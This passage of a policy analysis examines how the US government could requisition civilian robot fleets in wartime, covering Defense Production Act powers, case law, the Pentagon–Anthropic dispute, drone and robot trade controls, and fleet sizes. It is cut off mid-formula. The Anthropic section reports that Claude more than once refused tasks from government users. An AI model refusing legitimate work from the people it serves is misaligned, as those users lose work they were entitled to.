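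Within the cities the company has mapped, the army may do better to order rides than to take the cars, because the company would keep running the fleet, as airlines do in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. An order for rides would not provide cars for use at a front.

Title I also lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks necessary. This power is broader as written, but governments have seldom used it. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency invoked it to keep masks and gloves in the country. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats two findings as conditions for all of Title I: that a material is scarce and critical, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Defense Production Act itself requires them only for controlling a material's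 general distribution, so an ordinary rated order for rides wouldn't need them.

#### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's powers are temporary. They lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again for some weeks in late 2025. Congress then extended them to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extended them again, to 11 December 2026. On 2 September the President signed the stopgap spending act that contains the clause, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Title I orders will stop being available on 11 December unless Congress acts again. Sections 2644 and 4882 have no expiry date.

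The DPA Modernization Act, which the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026, would extend the DPA's powers to 30 September 2031. It would also narrow Title I, which the President may now use whenever he thinks it necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill he could use it only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that he had declared, or a public health emergency. This would restrict the Pentagon's use of priority ratings for routine weapons contracts in ordinary times, but it would do little to limit a President in a war, since he can declare a national emergency by proclamation. As of mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

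In 2026 the government was using the Act mostly to spend money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York and up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025. The Pentagon requested about $30 billion for the Act in the 2027 budget, including $5.6 billion for missile and munitions production. Title III could also pay for factories that make drone motors or batteries. These would do more to replace losses than requisitioning robots, but they take years to build.

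### When the President has no statute

A President who lacked a suitable statute might claim that his office lets him seize a fleet in an emergency, but the Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April that year, with a steel strike looming and American troops fighting in Korea, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The steel companies sued, and in June the Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, because no statute authorised the seizure and the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws.

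Truman could have tried to use existing statutes. Title II of the Defense Production Act was still in force, but his lawyers told the Court that its procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which later courts have followed most, explains why bypassing the statutes weakened Truman's case. Presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the President goes against its will. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes.

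A seizure of driverless taxis in an undeclared war would face a similar objection. Congress let the President's power to requisition equipment lapse, and it limited the transport power to time of war. The government would answer that Congress's silence since 1953 does not prohibit a seizure, but the company would probably have the better case. *Youngstown* also shows that courts can act quickly while troops are in the field, since the owners had their mills back within two months.

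The law makes exceptions for extreme situations. An army fighting on American soil may take what it needs on the spot under the doctrine of military necessity, but the Supreme Court held in 1851 that the danger must be immediate. A 2001 amendment to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the President confiscate the assets of foreign people, organisations or countries that he finds took part in hostilities against the United States. In a war with China, this could cover Chinese government-owned drones in an American warehouse. A private Chinese drone maker's stock would qualify only if the President found that the company itself had aided the hostilities.

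States have their own powers to requisition property, some broader than the federal government's. In California, where driverless taxis first became common, the governor may "commandeer or utilize any private property or personnel" he thinks necessary in a state of emergency, and the state must pay the reasonable value. The governor could therefore take driverless taxis to evacuate a city in an earthquake. But the law is for the state's own emergency work, so the governor couldn't use it simply to equip the federal army for a war abroad.

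### What the government would owe

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The market price or rent is usually enough for a truck. The leading case on compensation for a working business is *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949).

In November 1942 the army took over the Kimball laundry in Omaha, Nebraska, to wash soldiers' clothes, and used it until March 1946. It kept most of the staff. The company had nowhere else to work, so it stopped serving its customers. The lower courts awarded rent of about $70,000 a year, plus compensation for damage to the machinery, but nothing for the customers it had lost. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government must also pay for the loss of the customer routes during the occupation if the company could show that a buyer would have paid for them.

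The Court relied on the taking being temporary. When the government takes a factory permanently, the owner can use the money to start again elsewhere, so courts usually award nothing for lost business. Kimball could not sensibly start again elsewhere, because it had to expect its plant back at the end of each yearly term.

A taxi company that lost its whole network for nine months would be in much the same position. Its riders would switch to a rival and some would stay there, so the company could claim the value of those customers as well as rent for the cars. If the army took 300 of its 2,000 cars, the company would still be in business and would probably get only rent. Even the rent would be hard to calculate, because driverless taxis have no established rental market. The company could also claim more compensation if the army demanded its source code or software keys, since the Supreme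 Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

American owners are better protected on this point than Chinese owners, who could claim only direct losses under the April draft of the mobilisation law. The duty to pay also affects which power the government would choose. Under a Title I order it pays for the rides, while after a takeover under section 2644 it might have to pay for damage to a business that investors value at far more than its cars are worth.

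### The Pentagon and Anthropic

If the army needs the vendor to change a robot, money doesn't solve its problem. In 2026 a dispute over software came close to testing whether the government can compel a vendor to make such changes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (press reports usually call the latter "fully autonomous weapons").

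The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that in autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the military use Claude "for all lawful uses", or "all lawful purposes" in some accounts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomy and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomy and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

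On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets agencies shut out suppliers whose products someone might sabotage or subvert. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

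The government's threats to compel Anthropic and to exclude it contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is essential and the second that it is dangerous. The government chose exclusion, so no court has ruled on whether it could have compelled Anthropic.

#### Two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes that must be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. Later that month, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the Pentagon's action under section 3252 of title 10, the President's order and the ban on contractors. She struck them down on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", but accepted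 that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one. The case concerned section 4713 of title 41, a 2018 procurement law. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether the company met the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

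The split is partly due to differences between the two laws. Section 3252 concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 law refers to "any person". But the courts also disagree about the facts, since one found retaliation for speech and the other found a contract dispute.

Neither case is finished. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's March order had been on hold until the Washington ruling, and the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists it as still open in October. Officials were expected to appeal the August judgment as well, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

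For now both rulings apply. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Contractors may use it for other customers, and civilian agencies may buy it.

#### The arguments

The government's best argument is about who controls a weapon once a war has started. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology can endanger an operation even if the vendor has no wish to sabotage it. The institute supported the government in the Washington case. The D.C. Circuit had some evidence for this concern, since Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and the two sides had argued over whether their contract barred Claude's use in an operation then under way abroad. The fear is reasonable, because a commander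 can't stop to negotiate terms of service, and Ukraine lost its satellite link in October when its interceptors flew faster than a limit nobody had announced.

Anthropic's best argument is that its limits were a maker's judgement about what its product could safely do, and that the Pentagon was free to buy another. Amodei offered several times to help the department switch suppliers. The company also lacked the power that the government feared. Its lawyer told the California court that it could not stop a deployed model, change it, switch it off or see how the military used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Judge Lin found that the restrictions on the Pentagon were purely contractual. The refusals in the record before her occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model,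 and the company had worked to fix the problem.

The government's argument justifies buying from another company. It is a much weaker justification for barring contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, which is the part Judge Lin struck down. It is also not a strong argument for compelling Anthropic to supply its model while other companies will supply a similar one on the Pentagon's terms. Compulsion would be easier to defend if every capable vendor insisted on the same limits, because the Defense Production Act is meant for shortages.

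### Could the state make a vendor change a robot?

Robot vendors would be in a weaker position than Anthropic to challenge a risk designation. Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic posed no special risk relied heavily on the company having no access to Claude once the Pentagon had it. The vendor of a driverless car or a humanoid robot often keeps such access after the sale, so a court that accepted her reasoning could still uphold a designation against that vendor. However, the designation would only remove the robots from military use, while a requisitioning army wants to use them.

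The "any lawful use" rule may apply directly to robots, because a contract for a robot that runs on AI software might count as a contract for AI services. Boston Dynamics bans customers from arming its general-purpose robots. If the rule applies, the Pentagon would have to either buy from another company or demand that Boston Dynamics drop the ban.

Whether Title I could force a vendor to rewrite its software is an open question. A vendor could rely on the Commerce Department's regulations and argue that it doesn't supply an armed version, or that its ban on armed use is one of its regular terms of sale. The government could rely on its power to allocate services and facilities on conditions it sets. Its case would be strongest where the limit is only in the contract, because it could then ask for the same product without that clause. Its case would be weaker if engineers had to remove the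 limit from the design, because it would then be asking for something the vendor has never made.

Two earlier disputes left unsettled whether the government can compel a company to make something new. In March 2020 Trump used the Defense Production Act to press General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold but was already preparing to build. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order under the 1789 All Writs Act for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, partly because it would have had to sign the weakened program with its own key, much as a robot vendor would. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case before an appeal court could rule.

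Licence terms matter less once the government has taken a machine, because it is no longer the vendor's customer. Under section 1498 of title 28, a company whose patent or copyright the federal government uses without permission can sue for payment but cannot get a court order to stop the use. The army could therefore lawfully copy and alter a robot's software and pay compensation later. It would still need the source code and the signing key, and the vendor's engineers to explain them.

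No federal statute lets the President conscript the engineers who run a robot taxi network. The power to draft men into the armed forces lapsed in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. A programmer at the taxi company could resign on the day the government took over the network. William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for the federal government in 1918, faced the same risk with railway workers and raised their wages.

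## Trade controls on civilian robots

A government can requisition only the robots it can reach, and trade rules affect which robots are in the country when a war starts. Exporting countries worry that civilian machines will end up in a rival's army, as Chinese camera drones did in Ukraine. Importing countries worry that a rival's companies will keep remote access to machines they depend on. The United States responded to its concern about imports on 13 August 2026 by putting tariffs of up to 100% on foreign drones. It also made American drones easier to export that day.

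### China's controls since 2023

China makes most of the world's civilian drones, so its export rules affect more buyers than any other country's. It has required licences for some long-flying drones since 2015. On 31 July 2023 the Ministry of Commerce, the customs service and two defence agencies issued two more export controls, Announcements 27 and 28, which took effect that September.

Announcement 27 covered parts and related equipment, including aircraft engines above 16 kilowatts, sensitive thermal cameras, long-range radio links and anti-drone jammers. Announcement 28 put temporary controls on complete drones. Exporters needed a licence for a drone that could fly out of its operator's sight for at least 30 minutes, weighed over 7 kg at take-off or 4 kg empty, and had one of several listed features, such as equipment for dropping a load, a sensitive thermal camera or a radio more powerful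 than civilian rules allow.

The rules also included an end-use clause, which bars Chinese companies from exporting any civilian drone, however small, if they know or should know that the buyer wants it for military purposes. This clause mattered more to Ukraine than the thresholds did, because a typical FPV attack drone, which weighs a few kilograms and flies for perhaps 10 to 20 minutes, needed no licence on technical grounds.

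In September 2024 China ended the temporary controls on complete drones, tightened some controls on parts and kept the end-use clause. Since April 2025 exporters have also needed licences for several heavy rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Some high-performance electric motors use these magnets, so a company that stops buying Chinese motors may still need Chinese magnets.

The effects on Ukrainian manufacturers are hard to measure. Many reported that Chinese suppliers refused orders, asked for more paperwork or sold only through intermediaries in other countries. Some of these problems began before September 2023, so the suppliers' own caution probably explains part of them. In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped selling Mavic camera drones to Ukraine while still selling them to Russia. China denied arming either side.

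Chinese customs data cast doubt on whether the end-use clause restricted everyone equally. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that China had exported more than 300,000 miles of fibre-optic cable to Russia that August. Telephone companies may have bought some of it, but Russian forces were using large amounts for cable-guided drones.

Ukrainian drone production kept growing under the controls, but they pushed manufacturers to look elsewhere for parts. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said contained no Chinese components.

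The clearest effect on an American company came from China's October 2024 sanction on Skydio, the largest American maker of small drones. The sanction, imposed after Skydio sold drones to Taiwan's fire service, barred Chinese companies from dealing with the company. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and limited customers to one battery per drone. It expected no new supplier until the following spring. Chinese companies also began to restrict sales of motors, batteries and flight controllers to other American and European buyers, according to press reports that winter.

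### The multilateral lists

Two groups of states coordinate most other controls on drones. One is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has coordinated exports of arms and dual-use goods since 1996. It classifies drones mainly by endurance. Its list covers drones that can fly out of their operator's sight for an hour or more, and those that can do so for 30 minutes to an hour if they can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 km/h.

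The Missile Technology Control Regime, founded in 1987 and now with 35 members, is meant to limit the spread of systems that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest controls apply to drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Milder controls apply to any drone with a range of at least 300 km, and to drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight and spray from a tank of more than 20 litres, which include some large crop-spraying models.

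Neither arrangement is a treaty. Members write the lists into their own laws and decide on each licence themselves. Russia belongs to both groups and can block changes to the Wassenaar list, which require consensus. China belongs to neither, although its law uses many of the same thresholds.

Ground robots mostly fall outside export control lists. The Wassenaar Arrangement's entry for robots covers models built to work with explosive munitions, withstand high radiation or operate at altitudes above 30 km. A humanoid that stacks shelves meets none of these descriptions, though the exporter might need a licence for an advanced chip inside it.

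### The American export rules of 2026

Under the old American rules, most commercially available drones required an export licence, according to the law firm Steptoe. In January 2026, in one of two steps to relax the rules, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let companies export civilian drones with an endurance of less than an hour to most Wassenaar states without a licence. BIS (2026) justified this by the "broad foreign availability" of such aircraft.

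The second rule, which took effect on 13 August, raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours, according to the official BIS abstract, and dropped the gust test. American companies can now send drones below the new threshold to most destinations without a licence, according to Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026). The United States has moved away from the Wassenaar thresholds that it helped to write.

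WSGR's *U.S. Commerce Department Streamlines Drone Export Controls* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the new rule tightens a few controls while loosening others. Missile-technology controls apply to any drone with a range of 300 km or more, according to Learn Export Compliance, a training company. BIS also kept its restrictions on sales to sanctioned countries and to certain military users. Baker McKenzie explains that BIS added drone categories to the list of products covered by these military end-use controls. An American company could therefore sell a small drone to a Chinese farmer without a licence but would need one to sell it to the Chinese army.

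A drone counts as military under the revised rules if its maker designed or modified it for military requirements. BIS looks for at least one feature that a civilian model would not ordinarily have. This test suits converted drones better than an endurance limit does, since a Ukrainian workshop can turn a civilian drone into a weapon without increasing its flight time.

### One delivery drone under each rule

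A hypothetical but ordinary delivery drone weighs 20 kg at take-off with a 4 kg parcel, flies for 45 minutes and covers up to 45 km. It flies out of its operator's sight, copes with gusts of 50 km/h, releases parcels in the air and has a normal daylight camera. It recharges on a docking station between flights.

| Export rule | Does it catch the drone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No | Its range is far below 300 km and it has no spray tank |
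| Wassenaar list, which the EU also follows | Yes | It flies for 30 to 60 minutes and can handle the gusts |
| American rules before 2026 | Yes, for most destinations | They used the same thresholds |
| American rules since 13 August 2026 | Only for sanctioned countries and certain military users | Its endurance is below three hours |
| China's temporary rule, 2023–24 | Yes | It exceeded the weight and endurance limits and could drop a load |
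| China's rules since September 2024 | Probably | The older controls on endurance and gusts remain |
| China's end-use clause | Only if the exporter knows or should know of a military purpose | The clause ignores technical features |

More of these rules apply to this delivery drone than to an FPV attack drone, which is too small and flies too briefly for almost all of them. The thresholds were designed for long-range surveillance and missile-like aircraft, not for cheap drones that armies replace every day. Of the controls described here, only those on parts and end use are likely to cover the FPV drone.

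### Chinese software in American cars

The American rule for cars, which the Commerce Department published on 16 January 2025, is the most precise of the import controls. It covers the systems that connect a car to the outside world and the software that drives it automatically. Companies may not import or sell cars with such software if its supplier is owned by, controlled by or subject to the jurisdiction of China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and the ban on connectivity hardware with model year 2030.

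*Regulating Autonomy*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, quotes Elizabeth Cannon, who ran the office responsible, as saying that carmakers had probably asked for two years to replace the software and that her office thought one was enough. The office gave them much longer for hardware because new suppliers are harder to find. Companies must file a declaration of compliance at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year.

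The rule covers the parts that could give a vendor access to a car after selling it, but not the bodywork. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has used vehicles built in China by Zeekr and fitted its own driving and communication systems in the United States. The rule excludes vehicles above 10,000 pounds, so it would not apply to buses like the Yutongs in Oslo.

### Foreign drones on the Covered List

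A blunter American rule applies to drones. Almost any product with a radio transmitter needs authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, before companies can import or sell it. The FCC cannot authorise anything on its "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk.

Congress had required a security review of the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel by 23 December 2025. The day before the deadline, the FCC listed every drone made outside the United States, along with critical components. CBS News' *FCC banning new foreign-made drones, a move China calls "discriminatory"* reports that the review had found that drones from any foreign country posed unacceptable risks. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Bans Import of Foreign Drones and Critical Components* notes that the ban applies regardless of country of origin or buyer.

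The listing stops new models only. Owners can keep flying their drones, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC had already authorised. There are also several exceptions:

- drones and parts on the Pentagon's list of approved models, until 2028
- drones assembled in the United States with at least 65% American components by value, until 2028
- models that the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security approves individually
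- toy drones, since June 2026

The US tariffs of August 2026 raise the cost of foreign drones that companies may still sell. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* (2026) bases them on a Commerce Department investigation into national security. Baker McKenzie lists a 100% tariff on docking stations, drones above 25 kg and drones with thermal cameras. The rate for most others is 25%. It is capped at 15% for qualifying products from the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and a few other places, and at 10% for qualifying British products.

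If a Chinese company made the delivery drone in the example and the FCC had not authorised it by December 2025, no American business could import it for ordinary commercial use without an exception. An older model could still be imported at a 25% tariff, but its docking station would cost twice as much.

### The "military-grade" proposal

In 2026 the FCC began to close the gap for older models. In March it proposed banning further imports of older equipment from companies such as Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and it adopted the ban on 26 June. According to DroneXL (2026), the ban did not cover drones only because the FCC had limited it to products listed in 2024 or earlier. On 17 July the agency proposed a similar ban for some drones and for the equipment named in the law on DJI and Autel.

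Four days later it proposed a ban based on what a drone can do. The FCC (2026) notice would stop imports and sales of already authorised foreign drones and components if they fall into any of seven categories:

1. drones weighing 55 pounds (25 kg) or more at take-off
2. drones that can spray pesticides and similar substances
3. drones with thermal cameras
4. drones with lidar, which measures distances with a laser
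5. docking stations
6. drones specially designed to carry military equipment
7. drones and control systems built for swarms, including those for light shows

The FCC gives a military reason for each category. Docking stations, for example, allow drones to operate around the clock and could serve as launch points for a swarm. A sprayer could spread a chemical or biological agent. But builders use lidar to map sites, firefighters use thermal cameras to find people, and farmers use sprayers to treat crops. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) calls the definition "extremely broad". Under this definition, the delivery drone in the example would remain legal at 20 kg, but its docking station would count as military-grade.

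The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, supports a definition based on capability (FDD, 2026). It accepts that not every heavy drone is a threat, but argues that drones that combine advanced features with foreign ties deserve stricter scrutiny. This argument is stronger against remote access by a Chinese vendor than against a Swiss mapping drone, which the proposal would also cover unless it qualified for an exception.

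The proposal would not stop the federal government from importing the same drones for its own use. The FCC's notice also expressly rules out any effect on people's continued use of drones they already own. *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban* (Timm, 2026), an article in the gun magazine Recoil, nonetheless suggests that the rules might retroactively bar the use of some features.

The FCC's proposed ban on "military-grade" drones would give companies 180 days to stop importing and selling them, according to DroneDeploy's *The FCC's "military-grade" drone proposal* (2026), a guide from a software company whose customers use many of the affected drones. The public could comment until 2 September. TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it* reports that even Skydio, which stands to gain from a ban, would not fully endorse the proposal. The 98.6% figure is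 weak evidence of public opinion, because people who fly such drones had the most reason to comment.

The FCC does not appear to have decided. Timm still described the rules as proposals on 1 December, three months after comments closed. In the Huawei case, the agency decided about seven weeks after comments closed. The delay may be due to the opposition, or to the larger number of businesses that depend on these products.

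### Humanoids and other ground robots

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List. According to the law firm Fenwick (2026), these are mobile machines, including humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots. Another law firm, Sidley (2026), says the definition also includes wheeled and tracked platforms. As with drones, the ban covers only new models, but for robots only the Pentagon can grant exceptions.

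The security agencies, quoted in the FCC (2026) notice, justified the listing by citing dependence on foreign supply and the risk that hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". Researchers found a hidden data link in Unitree's G1 humanoid, which supports the concern about spying. There is no public case of a vendor taking over a humanoid, though many models have software that would make it possible.

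China holds roughly 85% of the world market for humanoids, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots. Here's why* (2026), so the listing affects Chinese companies most. Beijing accused the United States of protectionism. The FCC's rule does apply based on where a robot is made, not on the maker's nationality, so an American company that built its robots in Mexico would need an exception too.

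The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that favours the measure, describes it as both industrial and security policy. It argues that the United States acted before foreign robots became as embedded in homes and factories as Huawei's equipment had been in phone networks. Timing is the strongest part of this argument, because a ban on new models causes little disruption when few people own old ones. Drones were a much harder case because DJI already dominated the market.

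### Europe's lighter rules

The European Union has no general ban on foreign drones, cars or humanoid robots, and its main rules apply to all manufacturers, wherever they are based. Since August 2025, many internet-connected radio products have had to meet cybersecurity requirements before sale, Inside Unmanned Systems reports. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers nearly all products with digital elements, has required manufacturers to report serious vulnerabilities since September 2026. Most of the act's other requirements take effect in December 2027.

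These laws should make it harder for a criminal to hack a robot. They do much less to stop a vendor from misusing its own legitimate access, which is what worried Oslo's transport company. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a way to restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including connected vehicles and drones. Some governments have taken narrower steps. The Polish army, for example, barred Chinese-made cars from its protected sites in February 2026. This keeps the cars' cameras out of those sites, but the cars can still use the roads nearby.

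EU law lets authorities require an export licence for a product that is not on the EU's control list if the buyer intends it for military use in a country under an arms embargo. China's end-use clause is broader as written, because it applies to every destination.

### Should civilian fleets count as military strength?

If civilian robots can become weapons, an export licensing official might treat a large civilian fleet as part of the buyer's army, and an analyst comparing two countries' forces might add it to the total. Ukraine's early use of hobby drones supports both ideas, as do the peacetime duties in China's 2026 mobilization law. Because of those duties, a delivery fleet in Shenzhen is closer to military use than a similar fleet in a country that has made no such preparations.

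A fleet of civilian drones adds less military capacity than its size implies. At the rate Molloy estimates Ukraine used drones in 2025, 1,000 delivery drones would replace less than four hours of losses. The comparison is rough, because a delivery drone kept behind the front could last for months. It still suggests that export officials should worry more about a regular supply of motors, or equipment for a motor factory, than about the sale of one fleet.

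Trade controls burden all users of civilian robots, though nearly all of these robots will never be used in a war. DJI has reportedly held about 80% of the American drone market. In *Drones For Them But Not For Us?*, a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Stanley (2026) says that the American equivalent of an $800 DJI drone cost three times as much and performed worse. He fears that only companies, police and the armed forces will be able to afford drones. The ACLU campaigns against police surveillance, but Stanley reports that many police officers also expect the ban to cripple their drone programmes.

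Import bans also have a military drawback. If Americans own fewer drones, the government has fewer to requisition and fewer hobbyists to train its pilots. Stanley notes that the Pentagon wanted 30,000 small attack drones in the first phase of one programme, which could take up much of the country's limited production. The ban improves working control over the drones that remain, since fewer will depend on a Chinese vendor, but it may leave the country with fewer drones and pilots for some years.

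The FCC answers that the protected market is attracting investment. DroneXL (2026) reports the agency's figure of more than $4 billion invested in American drone and related companies since December 2025. The agency cannot attribute all of that to the listing, because the Pentagon was expanding its drone purchases at the same time. Investment also takes time to increase production, and a new American factory may still depend on Chinese magnets and battery cells.

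Controls on finished machines also do little to limit the spread of designs that anyone can copy. Export law generally exempts published software, so the free flight-control software Betaflight needs no licence. Boulanin, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, and Righetti argue that any motivated person or group can now build a mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary parts.

But they also think that closing robotics research indiscriminately would be very damaging, and prefer to judge each release by how easily someone could misuse it. A finished flight-control program is riskier than a theoretical paper, and swarming software is riskier than a surgical robot. Developers of the riskier kind could publish in stages or give access only to trusted users. This could slow the spread of new programs, but it can't recall the ones already in use.

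Controls can strengthen the rivals they are meant to hold back. For years the United States refused to sell armed drones to Turkey, and Turkey developed its own, including the Bayraktar TB2, which it then sold to Ukraine and many other countries. China's restrictions on drone parts are having a similar effect. They hurt Skydio for months, and a disruption that long could decide a short war. But because China imposed them in peacetime, foreign manufacturers had time to find other suppliers. A country that saved its restrictions for the start of a war would do more damage.

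It therefore makes sense to count civilian robotics in a military balance, mainly for its factories, parts and trained people. The existing robots also count, as a stock that might last weeks or months, minus those the state could not find, unlock or convert.

End-use rules are the best basis for export decisions, because they can leave honest buyers alone and still cover small drones that technical thresholds miss. They are weak against requisition, because a grocery chain can truthfully promise to use its drones only for deliveries, but that promise doesn't bind a government that takes them two years later. The exporting country could then ask the vendor to disable the fleet remotely, but importing countries are trying to remove that power.

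## What driverless cars and humanoid robots would be worth

The number of civilian robots a state could call on is growing quickly but is still small by military standards. In autumn 2026, the three driverless-taxi companies with known fleet sizes had about 9,000 cars in total. Announced production is often several times larger than the number of machines in service, so estimates of military value depend heavily on which number an analyst uses.

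### Driverless taxis in service

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* adds a target of 8,000 for the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The Chinese figures come from filings by Pony AI (*截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026) and WeRide (*截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩*, 2026).

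| Company | Driverless taxis | Date | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo (US) | About 4,000 | October 2026 | 8,000 by end of 2026; 20,000 by end of 2027 |
| Pony AI (China) | 2,768 | 30 September 2026 | 3,500 by end of 2026; over 4,000 more abroad under negotiation |
| WeRide (China) | Over 2,300, about 600 of them in the Middle East | 31 October 2026 | Wider service in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Europe |

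Baidu's Apollo Go, another large Chinese service, covered about 34 million km in the third quarter of 2026 and had reached 30 cities by October, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026). If each car drove between 150 and 280 km a day, Apollo Go had roughly 1,300 to 2,500 cars in use. Chinese companies therefore run more driverless taxis than American companies do, though several hundred of those are outside China. Amazon's Zoox and Tesla also run robotaxis in the United States. At the start of 2026, Zoox had only a few dozen, and most of Tesla's still carried a human monitor.

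Any one city has only part of the national fleet. Bloomberg estimated that at the start of September Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but just over 50 in Houston (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

In the Middle East, the Chinese company WeRide supplies the driving technology and remote support, and local partners pay for the cars. A Gulf government could requisition the cars from those partners, but it would still need WeRide's help to run them.

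### Delivery drones, humanoids and robot dogs

Delivery-drone companies usually publicise how many deliveries they have made rather than how many aircraft they have. Zipline, an American company that began by flying blood to Rwandan hospitals, passed two million deliveries in January 2026, after almost ten years of service. Wing, Alphabet's drone company, planned to serve 270 Walmart stores by 2027. Wing's larger model carries about 2.3 kg, so matching one ten-tonne truck would take more than 4,300 flights. These aircraft are valuable for small, urgent loads such as blood but of little use for ammunition or water.

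The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025. AgiBot and Unitree, both Chinese, made about 70% of them. Unitree's count of its own shipments was higher than Omdia's, so the total may be too low. Many of the robots went to laboratories, schools, shows and the makers' own data-collection centres, so the number shipped is a poor guide to the number doing regular jobs.

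Production targets for humanoids have been even less reliable. Tesla missed its 2025 target of about 5,000 Optimus robots, and in January 2026 Elon Musk said they were not yet doing useful factory work on any real scale. Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics, plans a factory able to make 30,000 robots a year by 2028.

Robot dogs are more common than humanoids. Unitree sold about 23,700 in 2024, roughly 70% of the world market, according to one industry estimate. Most are small machines for research and hobbyists. Boston Dynamics has sold more than 2,000 of its larger Spot robots, mainly for inspecting factories and power plants.

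### What a taxi fleet could carry

A simple formula gives a fleet's daily lift:

daily lift = vehicles × share available × payload × trips a day

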